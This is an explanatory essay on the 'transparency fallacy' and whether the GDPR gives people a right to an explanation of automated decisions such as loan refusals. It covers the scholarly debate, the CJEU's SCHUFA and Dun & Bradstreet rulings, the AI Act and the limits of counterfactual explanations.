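# The transparency fallacy and the right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions

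## What was "notice and choice", and what does the GDPR say about automated decisions?

The transparency fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a right to see how a system works gives people control over it. A person may receive an accurate account of a decision and still lack the time, expertise or legal power to change it. Lilian Edwards, then a professor of internet law, and Michael Veale, then a doctoral researcher in technology policy, used the phrase as a warning in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017). They were examining the popular claim that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a "right to an explanation" of decisions that computers make about them. They feared that such a right would end up like online privacy consent, which by then had a poor reputation.

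A refused loan can be an automated decision. Suppose a woman applies on a bank's website for €8,000 to replace her car. She enters her income, her rent, her job and how long she has held it. The bank adds her payment history from a credit bureau, and a few seconds later the page shows a refusal. Nobody at the bank has looked at the application. A program has estimated a 14 per cent chance that she will default, and the bank refuses everyone above 10 per cent.

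In an older, rule-based program, a person writes the rules, such as "refuse anyone who missed two payments in the past year", and the rule is the reason for a refusal. In machine learning, as Edwards and Veale describe it, developers instead feed both inputs and known outcomes into a learning algorithm, which produces a model whose logic is implicit. For loans, the inputs are the details of past borrowers, and the outcome (called the "ground truth") is whether each of them repaid. The algorithm compares the model's predictions with what happened, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

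Some of the resulting models are easy to read. The simplest kind multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the bank can look up how much a missed payment counted against an applicant. Others add up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no tests. An applicant's rent may raise the estimate in one tree, lower it in another, and matter in a third only because she changed jobs. The bank could print a complete and correct list of every test in every tree, but she would not find the reason for her refusal in it. The list would contain patterns among past borrowers, without any explanation of why those patterns hold.

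### How notice and choice worked

Under notice and choice, companies tell people about their data practices, and people accept or refuse. The United States built much of its online privacy regulation on this model. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, dates it to the late 1990s, when websites began voluntarily posting descriptions of how they handled data.

Notice and choice has three steps. First, a company writes a privacy policy and links to it from its site, often in small type at the bottom of the page. Second, the visitor gets a choice. This may be a box to tick or untick, a setting that stops one use of their data (such as its sale to other firms), or just the choice between using the site and leaving. Third, if the visitor stays or doesn't opt out, the law treats this as consent to whatever the policy disclosed, even if the visitor never opened it.

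The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed this arrangement in a 1998 report, which described choice as "simply clicking a box on the computer screen". The FTC also gave the policies some force by suing companies that broke their promises, though the companies largely decided what to promise. Congress wrote the model into law for financial institutions in 1999, and about a dozen states had adopted consumer privacy laws of the same type by 2023.

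European law is stricter than the American approach. Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act, so a pre-ticked box does not count, and consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, considers this far better than the American approach but thinks it still fails, because a click is poor evidence that people have understood what they agreed to. In one study he cites, requiring people to click "I agree" beside a set of terms raised readership by 1 per cent.

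### Why it failed

Hardly anyone reads the policies, partly because reading them would take so long. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites. The shortest had 144 words, the longest 7,669, and the median 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high-school education, the median policy takes ten minutes to read. They estimated from audience figures for March 2008 that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, at home and at work. Reading the policy of each site would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, with a range of 181 to 304 hours a year. Skimming each policy for one simple fact would still take 154 hours a year.

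The number of sites is the uncertain part of this estimate. No annual count existed, so McDonald and Cranor scaled up monthly figures with a correction for repeat visits, and they acknowledged that sites under common ownership may share a policy. Their estimate of the national cost, $781 billion a year, is even less certain, because most of it comes from valuing time spent reading at work at twice the average wage. Other assumptions lowered the estimates. They assumed that people read each policy only once a year and never compared two sites, although comparison was the point of the FTC's vision of a market in privacy practices. Even half of 244 hours would be an absurd amount of time to spend reading policies. *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017) quotes Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, as saying that even she did not spend that long on them.

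In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 participants to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, to see how they would treat its policies. A quick-join option let participants accept the privacy policy without seeing it, and 74 per cent chose it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would take about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had planted clauses in the terms under which NameDrop would pass users' data to the National Security Agency and to employers, and would take the user's first-born child as payment. About 98 per cent of participants missed these clauses, and 93 per cent agreed to the terms.

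Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* says that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class. That is a narrow sample, and students may not see joining a social network as a weighty decision. Still, the reading times measure behaviour, and surveys of self-reported habits point the same way. In one that Solove cites, 4.5 per cent of respondents said they always read websites' privacy notices.

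Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argued that shorter and clearer policies would not have solved the problem. He calls the whole approach "privacy self-management", in which the law gives people rights to notice, access and consent, and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. Part of the problem is what people know and how they reason. In a 2005 survey that Solove discusses, 75 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy could not share their information with other companies. Full notices are too complicated to follow, but shortening them leaves out the consequences that would make them worth reading.

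The more damaging part of the argument is that some obstacles would remain even for a rational and well-informed reader. One is the number of companies whose notices a person would have to read. Solove compares the internet user to a student whose five or six teachers each assign a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening, which together is more than the student can finish. A law that improves each company's notice does not reduce the number of companies, and many firms hold data on people who have never heard of them.

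Aggregation is another problem, because somebody can combine two harmless facts that a person revealed in different years to infer a third that she would never have disclosed. She could not have weighed that risk when she agreed, because the inference may depend on data she had not yet given and on an analytical method not yet invented. The harms also tend to be small, scattered and late, while the benefit of clicking "accept" is immediate. Solove compares privacy violations to bee stings, since one is a nuisance but hundreds can kill.

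People usually can't negotiate online terms either. They must accept or refuse them as a whole, and refusing can mean going without services they need for their social and working lives. The GDPR's stricter standard adds another problem. Companies need separate consent for each type of processing, and people who constantly receive requests think less about each one. Solove calls this consent fatigue.

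He did not conclude that the law should abolish consent. Some people do want to trade data for discounts, and a regulator who decides for them restricts the freedom it is trying to protect. Susser (2019) argued in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that notices are worth keeping even if nobody treats them as a basis for consent, because they are among the few established tools that let people learn what happens to their data. The evidence above does not refute him, since it counts against treating a posted notice as proof of agreement, not against disclosure itself.

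### The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. Its rules on automated decisions take up little of the text, and an earlier version of them appeared in the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Under the GDPR, the loan applicant is the "data subject", the person the personal data are about, and the bank is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

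Article 22(1) gives data subjects the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as health, reliability or economic situation. If a loan officer reviews the score and has real power to depart from it, the decision is not solely automated and the right does not apply. The refusal in the example meets both conditions, and Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an illustration.

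Article 22(2) then sets out three exceptions. A controller may make a solely automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject;
- EU or national law authorises it and also lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the data subject has given explicit consent.

The third exception relies on consent, as notice and choice did. A bank that wants to automate its lending can add a consent box to its application form, and an applicant who needs the money has a strong reason to tick it.

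The exceptions require safeguards. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on a contract or on explicit consent must at least allow the data subject to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the controller relies on a statute, the statute must contain the safeguards. Under Article 22(4), controllers may base these decisions on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and safeguards are again required.

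This wording may change. The European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped the change, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position in October 2026 and was then due to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The 2016 text applies until those talks produce a law.

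Articles 13, 14 and 15 impose separate duties to inform the data subject. All three use the same wording to require the controller to disclose the existence of automated decision-making of the kind Article 22 covers and, at least in those cases, "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the data subject. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, and the information is due at that moment, so the bank owes it to the applicant as she fills in the form. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as the credit bureau's file, and normally allows a month at most. Article 15 gives the data subject a right of access, so the controller has to answer her request whether she makes it before or after the refusal.

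None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision, but Recital 71 does. It lists safeguards that should accompany automated decisions. Like Article 22(3), it includes human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a chance to challenge the outcome, but it adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A recital is an introductory paragraph that guides the interpretation of an EU law but is not binding by itself. The woman who was refused a loan therefore has binding rights to contest the decision and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers have argued since 2016 over whether these two rights together entitle her to the explanation that only the recital mentions.

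## Does the GDPR give people a right to an explanation?

A short paper for computer scientists did much to popularize the claim that the GDPR contains a right to explanation. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the new law would "effectively create" such a right, so that a user could ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. The industry had a reason to pay attention because the GDPR also allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater.

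Goodman and Flaxman made their legal argument in only a few sentences, citing the safeguards in Article 22 and the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Articles 13 and 14 require. They proposed that an explanation of an algorithm's decision should at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions. A person could then find out which inputs matter most, or whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority. They did not work out whether the law requires a bank to explain how its model works in general or why it refused a particular applicant.

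### The case against the right

Researchers, officials and journalists soon repeated the claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that it was wrong. They began by distinguishing several possible meanings of "explanation".

An explanation of system functionality describes how a system works in general, including the types of data it uses, its criteria and its purpose. An explanation of a specific decision gives the reasons for one result. The bank in the loan example could explain its system's functionality by telling every applicant that its model considers income, rent and payment history. To explain the specific decision, it would have to tell the woman how her rent and recent change of job led to an estimate of 14 per cent.

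What a controller can explain also depends on timing. Before a decision, it can normally explain only the system's functionality, because there is no result to give reasons for, but afterwards it can explain both the functionality and the decision. Wachter and colleagues allowed for one exception, in which people can work out in advance how a model will treat them because it is very simple and the controller has disclosed it fully. The public debate was about a right to have a specific decision explained after the controller had made it, so Wachter and colleagues searched the GDPR for that right.

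They looked first at Article 22(3), whose list of minimum safeguards does not include the explanation that Recital 71 mentions. They argued that the recital could not fill this gap, citing a 1989 judgment in which the EU's highest court held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. They saw no ambiguity in the list for the recital to resolve. They also thought it would be unfair to fine companies for breaching a duty that no binding provision clearly stated.

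The drafting history suggested to Wachter and colleagues that the omission was deliberate. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation. The European Parliament then proposed adding one to the binding article on automated decisions, but the Council preferred to put it in a non-binding recital, and the final text followed the Council. Wachter and colleagues reasoned that if the legislators had wanted a binding right, they could have adopted the Parliament's proposal.

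Articles 13 and 14 did not help either, because a notice given before any decision can describe only the system's functionality. Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because the applicant can make an access request after the refusal. Wachter and colleagues relied on the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which covers the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, and a controller envisages consequences before they happen. The German version refers to intended consequences, which also suggests information about what a system is for. They concluded that "logic involved" should have the same general, forward-looking meaning as the words around it. Otherwise, they argued, the provision would make little sense when someone invoked it after a decision.

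Wachter and colleagues admitted that the wording alone could not settle the question, so they also examined how countries had applied the similar right of access in the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, had to disclose which data it had used but not the weights, the scoring formula or the groups with which it compared people. Austrian practice was less clear. In one decision, the Austrian data protection commission thought the right could extend to the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secret protection. This was weak evidence for a general European rule, and it concerned a law that the GDPR was about to replace.

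They concluded that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed" that a controller uses automated decision-making and of how the system works in general. They called the lack of a right to explanation a critical gap and warned that the GDPR could prove "toothless". The first of their eight recommendations was to add a right to explanation to Article 22(3). They also wanted legislators to make clear that Article 22 is a prohibition, close the loophole for decisions with nominal human involvement, and let a trusted third party examine algorithms that companies keep secret.

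They also considered how a right to an explanation might still emerge, and thought the courts were the most plausible source. Judges might read such a right into Article 22(3), on the grounds that nobody can contest a decision without understanding it, or they might interpret Article 15 more broadly than Wachter and colleagues did.

### The reply from "meaningful information"

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought that both earlier papers had neglected the most important words, "meaningful information". Under the 1995 directive, people could ask for "knowledge of the logic involved". Under the GDPR, they are entitled to *meaningful* information, and Selbst and Powles asked to whom it must be meaningful, and for what purpose.

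They answered that it must be meaningful to the data subject, who probably has no technical training, and that it should be judged by what it allows her to do. At a minimum, it must allow her to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. The woman refused a loan would need to understand the refusal well enough to contest it, or to tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. They did not want the law to prescribe one form of explanation, such as a list of the main factors, because a rigid rule might exclude useful systems that a company could explain in another way.

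They criticized the distinction between functionality and specific decisions on technical grounds. Once trained, a typical machine-learning model produces the same output from the same inputs. Someone with the applicant's data and a complete explanation of the model could therefore work out her result. The distinction between explanations given before and after a decision fails for the same reason, since the bank can run her data through the model before it decides.

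This is correct about complete explanations, but nobody in the debate thought the GDPR required them. A printout of the bank's decision trees would be complete but useless to the applicant. The bank can realistically give her only a summary, such as the average importance of each input. Selbst and Powles conceded that such a summary may explain a good deal to a typical applicant and nothing to an unusual one. Their functional test is the better reply to Wachter and colleagues because, under it, a summary is inadequate if it leaves the unusual applicant unable to use her rights.

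They conceded more on Article 22, agreeing that its text does not create a right to explanation and that Recital 71 is not binding. But they located the right in Articles 13 to 15, so it did not matter to their argument that Article 22(3) doesn't mention explanation, and they thought the recital could still guide the interpretation of those articles. They considered the drafting history inconclusive. Negotiators reject many proposals, and the GDPR's negotiators may have left explanation out of Article 22 because other articles already covered it.

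They did not fully answer the argument from "envisaged consequences". They offered two readings and declined to choose between them. The phrase might be a separate requirement to say what the result will be used for, such as setting an interest rate. Or it might qualify "logic involved", so that the controller has to explain how the system treats this particular person.

The dispute was partly about terminology. Wachter and colleagues accepted that people could demand an explanation of how a system works, and Selbst and Powles complained that a title denying any "right to explanation" would help companies deny even that. The substantive disagreement was over whether people could demand the reasons for their own results. Draft guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in October 2017 did not resolve it. According to Selbst and Powles, the draft stated that people can challenge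 a decision only if they fully understand how and on what basis it was made, but also that Article 15 implied general oversight "rather than a right to an explanation of a particular decision". Other scholars, including Margot Kaminski, agreed that the right exists, but only the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) could give an answer that bound national courts.

### How the CJEU answered

The court first dealt with who makes an automated decision. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a loan after receiving a score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The bureau argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise an applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, since the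 bureau would deny having decided anything and the lender might not know how the score was calculated. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, the reading Wachter and colleagues had wanted the legislators to confirm. The ruling did not settle how much a controller must disclose under Article 15, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

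This question came up in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice of the EU case that began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more.

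In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify withholding the information. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but she could not understand from this how it had arrived at her score. The decision became final, and CK asked Vienna's city authorities to enforce it. They refused on the ground that the company had already done enough, although it had given her no more information since the ruling, so CK had to go to court again.

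The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give CK. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value each factor had contributed in her case, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want this check because the information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. In 2022 the court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

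On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result. Its reasoning was close to Selbst and Powles's functional test. The court said the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The court cited Recital 71 in support but based the right on Article 15.

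A controller must therefore explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from giving one. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court summarised the duty as letting people understand which of their data the controller used and how. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the favourable result it had reported to CK and the assessment that led to her being refused.

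Handing over the algorithm would not meet this standard, because the CJEU held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A bank therefore could not comply by providing a useless printout of decision trees. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed her result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. It left that decision to the Vienna court.

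The ruling also stops companies from deciding for themselves whether a trade secret justifies withholding an explanation. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much of it the data subject may see.

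### What survives of the 2017 arguments

The main conclusion of Wachter and colleagues no longer describes EU law. Where Article 22 applies, a person can ask for an explanation of her own result, and a general account of how the system works is not enough. Their argument that "envisaged consequences" narrows "logic involved" also failed. The CJEU treated the consequences of the processing as a separate item of information, which was the first of the two readings Selbst and Powles had offered. It interpreted the provision by its wording, context and purpose, and gave no weight to the rejected drafts.

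Several of the premises are still sound. Article 22(3) still does not mention explanation, and Recital 71 is still not binding. The court used the recital to interpret a different article. A notice given while an applicant fills in a form still cannot contain the reasons for a refusal that has not happened yet. Wachter and colleagues had also named a broad reading of Article 15 as one way the right might emerge, although elsewhere in the paper they called it unlikely.

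Their points about scope have held up best. The right covers only solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *SCHUFA* extended it to scores on which others rely heavily, but if a loan officer seriously assesses the applicant's file and treats the score as one factor among several, the bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply. Trade secrets can still limit what a person learns, although someone independent must now approve the limit. CK's case also shows how much effort it can take to enforce the right. More than five years after her final victory in Austria, the CJEU's ruling sent her case back to the Vienna court, which still had to decide what the company must tell her.

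### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that are not solely automated. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The affected person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A loan applicant could therefore use Article 86 even if a loan officer had made the final choice. She must believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

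Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The postponed provisions listed in the proposal include the rules that define a high-risk system, but not Article 86. If those rules are delayed, it is doubtful whether an applicant could rely on Article 86 before they apply.

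The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a package to cut businesses' compliance costs. For the GDPR, the Commission proposed to replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a statement of when controllers may make them. The three grounds would have stayed the same, but the contract ground would have become easier to use. A bank could have called an automated decision "necessary" for a loan contract even if an employee could have made it. Wachter and colleagues had criticised "necessary" as so vague that controllers might be able to define it for themselves. The proposal would have resolved much of that doubt in the controllers' favour.

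The Council's early draft dropped this change, but the final wording of Article 22 depends on the negotiations with Parliament.

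## Why might an explanation not help the person who receives it?

In 2017 Edwards and Veale thought that the GDPR offered only "shaky foundations" for a right to an explanation. The CJEU has since provided firmer ones, but their main warning did not depend on the legal question. They doubted that the right would help many people even if it existed. Their argument compares it with online consent:

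1. Consent failed to give people control over their data because individuals lack the time, resources and expertise to use it.
2. People need the same time, resources and expertise to obtain an explanation, understand it and act on it.
3. A law that relies on individuals to ask for explanations therefore risks failing in the same way.

Edwards and Veale (2018) argued in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that rights people can hardly use are dangerous because they create an "illusion that something has been done while in fact things are no better". In their view, online consent now mainly gives legal cover to companies that collect data from people who don't realise it.

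They supported the second premise with the example of access requests, which people already used to find out what data a company held about them. They wrote that these requests take so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively, but they gave no figures. They also pointed out that legal aid was shrinking and that many EU countries had no general system of class actions, so a person who received an unsatisfactory answer would often have to challenge it alone.

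Even moderate losses at each stage can leave very few people at the end. Suppose banks wrongly refuse credit to 1,000 people, each because of an error they could in principle discover. The figures in this table are invented.

| Stage | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that a machine decided | half | 500 |
| Ask for an explanation | one in ten | 50 |
| Receive a usable answer | half | 25 |
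| Spot the error | two in five | 10 |
| Win the challenge | half | 5 |

Better explanations would help some people, but not the 950 who never ask for one. If every answer were usable and everyone who asked spotted the error, 25 people would win. The same number would win if the answers stayed as poor as before but half of those who knew about the machine asked for an explanation, instead of a tenth. The calculation leaves out anyone who benefits because a bank that loses one case corrects the same error elsewhere.

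Edwards and Veale thought the transparency fallacy was "even worse than its consent cousin". A patient lawyer can read a privacy policy and work out roughly what the company intends to do, but some kinds of explanation of a machine-learning model may be of little use even to someone with plenty of time, money and training.

### What the loan applicant could learn

A model-centric explanation is general information about a model, the same for everyone the model is used to assess. It contains much of the same information as an explanation of system functionality, but the bank could also describe the past loans used to train the model and report the model's error rates. The loan applicant would not learn from it why she was refused. It would be more useful to a regulator, who could check, for example, whether the model makes more mistakes about young borrowers.

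A subject-centric explanation describes how the model treats one case. Edwards and Veale describe several versions. The bank could show the applicant which past borrowers most resemble her, describe the kind of people who received similar scores, or tell her how often the model is wrong about people like her. It could also give her a counterfactual explanation, which tells her which changes in her data would have changed the result. Edwards and Veale considered subject-centric explanations more promising than model-centric ones. In experiments they cite, people completed tasks far better with subject-centric explanations, even when both kinds contained the same amount of information.

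Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, did much to develop counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. A program finds such an explanation by looking for the smallest change to the person's data that would change the result. It only has to run the model on altered data, so the company need not reveal how the model works. These explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

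One decision can have many correct counterfactuals, some more useful than others. Suppose the credit bureau's file wrongly shows that the applicant missed a payment. The bank might tell her that she would have received the loan with €300 more income a month. That could help her plan another application, but she wouldn't learn about the error. She would see the mistake if the bank told her instead that she would have received the loan without the missed payment. The bank's program determines which explanation she gets.

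An explanation can describe a change that the person could not have made, as Wachter and colleagues found in their own test. They trained a neural network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, and then calculated the smallest change that would have given each of five students an average prediction. Under one measure of the "smallest change", one student needed a grade point average of 8.4 instead of 2.7, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Under another measure, the student could keep the same average but needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. The test also showed that a counterfactual can reveal the influence of race. In the final version, both black students would have received an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. Either could have used that as evidence of discrimination.

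Huang and Grote (2026) are more doubtful about using counterfactuals to contest decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, they separate "recourse", which aims to change a future decision, from "contestability", which aims to change a past one. Machine-learning researchers have mostly designed counterfactuals for recourse. Huang and Grote consider them an inefficient way to detect errors in data, and note that the person affected has to find the errors. They suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The loan applicant could then ask what the bank would have decided without the missed payment, but only if she already suspected that the payment mattered.

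An explanation can also expose a fault in the model without giving the applicant grounds to overturn her own result. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, imagine an applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This is a sign of a fault in the model, but the fault may affect people with slightly different data and not her. They argue that a lender should, by its own standards, reverse a decision if it used wrong data and the correct data would change the result, if equally good models disagree about the person, or if it ignored a fact that outweighs the prediction. Wrong data are probably the easiest of these for the applicant to prove. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data, so she could find the wrongly recorded missed payment without any explanation of the model.

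### Why unusual people may get the worst explanations

Many explanation methods approximate a complex model with a simpler one. The simpler model's fidelity is how closely its predictions match the original's. Some predictions will differ, because otherwise the bank could use the simpler model instead. Edwards and Veale compare this to drawing a smooth line through scattered points, which loses the outliers. The bank might tell the applicant that a recent change of job increased her risk. This could be true of most people with similar data but false for her, if the complex model counted her move from temporary to permanent work in her favour.

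Edwards and Veale suspected that people with unusual data are the most likely to ask for an explanation, since someone who finds a result strange may well have such data. Explanations might therefore not help the people who ask for them, though Edwards and Veale acknowledged that nobody had studied this.

Explanations may be less accurate for some people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity, or how closely explanations match the model's behaviour, on four popular datasets. It found gaps of up to 7 per cent between subgroups, and fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21 per cent below the overall average. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) defines the first measure as the average difference between groups and the second as the largest deviation of any one group from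 the average. This evidence is indirect, because the 2022 study compared demographic groups, and people who ask for explanations may not belong to the groups with the least accurate ones.

A counterfactual found by running the original model avoids the fidelity problem, because it is correct about that model even for an unusual person. It may still make little sense to her. Edwards and Veale describe a hypothetical applicant in an odd "pocket" of the model, where she could reverse a refusal by either raising or lowering the same value. They also note that some inputs have no everyday meaning. The networking site LinkedIn claimed to hold more than 100,000 variables on each user, and variables on such sites can include how long a person takes to click. A satisfactory explanation in those terms is hard to imagine.

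### When people need something other than an explanation

Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, searched for her own name and saw an advert that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser sold public records and had no arrest record for her. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she then searched for 2,184 full names on two websites, using first names given mostly to black or mostly to white American babies. On one site, 81 to 86 per cent of searches for names such as DeShawn and Jermaine brought up adverts suggesting an arrest. For names such as Jill and Emma, the word "arrest" appeared in 23 to 29 per cent of searches.

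Google already explained these adverts. A user who clicked a small symbol learned that the advert had appeared because the search matched the exact first and last name the advertiser had bid on. This explanation was accurate but did not mention race. Sweeney found the pattern only by comparing many searches, and even then she could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or the public's clicking habits had caused it. As Edwards and Veale point out, bias may become visible only when someone looks at all of a system's users together.

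Edwards and Veale used Sweeney's case to show a circularity in the GDPR. Article 22(4) requires safeguards when a controller bases a solely automated decision on sensitive data such as race, but it doesn't specify which safeguards. They thought a person in Sweeney's position might therefore claim the explanation mentioned in Recital 71. But she would have to show that the decision was based on race, and Google's system might have used only ordinary data that correlated with race. She could not find out which data it had used without something like the explanation she was asking for.

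This matters less for credit now that the CJEU has based the right to an explanation on Article 15, because a loan applicant doesn't have to prove that the bank used sensitive data. Someone who objects to an advert must first show that displaying it was a decision about her with legal or similarly significant effects, and Edwards and Veale doubted that Sweeney could have shown this.

Some people have no interest in the reasons for a decision. In *Google Spain*, which the CJEU decided in 2014, Mario Costeja González wanted Google searches for his name to stop returning an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. He won, establishing what became known as the right to be forgotten. According to Edwards and Veale, he apparently did not care why Google ranked the page so highly. But he could see the link he wanted removed, whereas a person refused credit usually can't see what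 went wrong. Edwards and Veale acknowledged that cases like his may not be typical and that an explanation may well help overturn a credit refusal.

### How far the comparison with consent holds

A person who asks for an explanation waives nothing, unlike a person who consents to data processing. Consent gives a company a legal ground to process her data, and explicit consent can even lift the ban on solely automated decisions. If she asks a bank to explain a refusal, the bank can't treat her request as acceptance of it. A useless answer may waste her evening, but she can still contest the decision or complain to the data protection authority.

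Explanations also place different demands on people's time than consent does. Companies ask everyone for consent before anything has gone wrong, whereas people ask for an explanation after a particular decision, usually because they have a grievance. Someone who badly needs a car may well read a page about why she was refused a loan to buy one. Few people apply for more than a handful of loans a year, so the large number of companies, one of the hardest problems for consent, is a minor problem for explanations.

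People with a grievance may still lack the expertise or money to pursue it, and even a determined claimant may need years, as CK did in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case. Some people never discover that they have a grievance. A man can't ask why a system hid a job advert from him if he doesn't know the advert existed. Even without the comparison, then, Edwards and Veale have a good argument that individual requests will help only some of the people harmed and will rarely expose discrimination against a group.

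Edwards and Veale's worry about false reassurance is harder to assess because it is a prediction about how legislators and the public will behave. They feared that excitement over explanations would convince people that no other solutions were needed, and that measures the two preferred, such as impact assessments, would suffer. They offered the history of consent as a warning, not as proof that this would happen.

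### Ananny and Crawford's critique of transparency

Edwards and Veale drew on *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018; first published online in December 2016), which questions the ideal of transparency in general and is not about the GDPR. According to the paper, the ideal assumes that people who observe a system gain insight and then knowledge, and can therefore govern the system and hold it accountable. But accountability also requires someone who can demand a justification and impose consequences. Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of the ideal, several of which apply directly to the loan applicant.

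Disclosure may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. It often relies on shame, which has little effect on an organisation that can tolerate bad publicity. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, who have so far withstood calls for transparency, partly because information often can't be traced to its source once brokers have traded it. They cite David Heald, a scholar of public-sector transparency, who warned in 2006 of a "transparency illusion", in which institutions publish information but nobody is in a position to use it to change anything, and the public may grow more cynical as it watches misconduct continue. Edwards and Veale cited Heald's phrase when they introduced their own, the "transparency fallacy". The loan applicant has some power because Article 22(3) lets her contest the refusal, but it doesn't oblige the bank to lend to her.

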